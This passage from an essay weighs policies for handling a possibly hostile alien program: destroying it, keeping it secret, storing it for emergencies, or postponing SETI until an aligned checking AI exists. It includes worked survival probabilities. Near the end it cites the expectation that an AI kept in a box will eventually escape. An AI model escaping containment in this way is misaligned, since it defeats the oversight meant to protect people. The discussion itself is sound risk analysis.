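Since the recipients couldn't confirm that the program was safe, they would need a policy that didn't depend on knowing. The most cautious is to destroy the message, which Hippke and Learned say risk-averse recipients would have to do with anything complex. This could work if only one telescope received it, and only once. If the signal repeats, as Turchin expects it would, somebody else can record it. He thinks a private dish one to three metres across might be enough for a strong signal, if its owner knew where to point it. Destroying the message also gives up any chance of rescue, so it is a poor policy for a civilisation in the desperate position Turchin describes.

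Turchin would rather keep the message secret. He proposes that only the discoverers and a small group of trustees should know exactly where it came from, and that nobody should publish it in full or store it on a computer connected to the internet. This conflicts with the astronomers' declaration, which calls for open reporting. Turchin's worry is that open reporting puts the decision in the hands of the most reckless person on Earth. If 10,000 people had the program, and each had only a one in a thousand chance of running it, the probability that none of them did would be

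0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000.

Secrecy is also dangerous. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) discusses an earlier analysis by Wisian and Traphagan, who feared that states would try to monopolise communication with the aliens, which could lead to war. Turchin describes a similar race, in which other countries hear that one country has a message and can't believe its promise not to run the code. A small group with sole access to alien technology might also be tempted to use it against everyone else. Secrecy therefore protects us from a hostile program only if we can trust the people who keep the secret, and they would be under great pressure from the program and their own governments.

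If the secret got out, Turchin would have governments ban people from downloading the message or owning the equipment to do so, and use a satellite to jam the signal. The ban might slow people down, but it would restrict much ordinary astronomy, and any government that wanted the program could ignore it.

Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone the search for alien signals until we have a strong AI of our own, which could check messages as antivirus software checks files. A participant in the online discussion *X-risks of SETI and METI?* tentatively agrees with waiting, because once we know that aliens exist, we can't go back to not knowing. If we waited, we would have records of how the checking AI was built, because we would have built it, but we would still have to confirm that it was aligned. Turchin also admits that an alien AI that had been evolving for millions of years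 might defeat ours. He thinks a postponement is unlikely anyway, because so many enthusiasts and independent groups are searching. The physicist Alexander Panov told him that a postponement would not work, and that a controlled international programme would have a better chance of putting strict rules into practice.

If a message has already arrived, waiting can mean storing the program and running it only in an emergency. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving alone, the program has a 50% chance of saving us and otherwise kills us, and there is a 50% chance that we would see a fatal disaster coming in time to use it. Our chance of survival would be

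0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 85%

compared with 80% if we never ran the program and 50% if we ran it at once. With Turchin's 1% chance of surviving alone, waiting would give us only about 26%, and running it immediately would be better. Both results assume that nobody steals the program or panics too soon.

Hippke and Learned favour reading an incoming message, even though they argue that nobody can make a complex one safe with certainty. These positions are consistent, because a risk we can't remove may still be worth taking. But Hippke and Learned give no figures for the risk or the benefit. If an AI in a box will escape sooner or later, as they expect, the box does little to reduce the long-run risk of running a program. That risk then depends mostly on how likely the program is to be hostile, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Their advice is much more convincing for plain text and simple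 images, which we could print out and read with every computer switched off. A text might still mislead us, but its content couldn't change in response to the reader.
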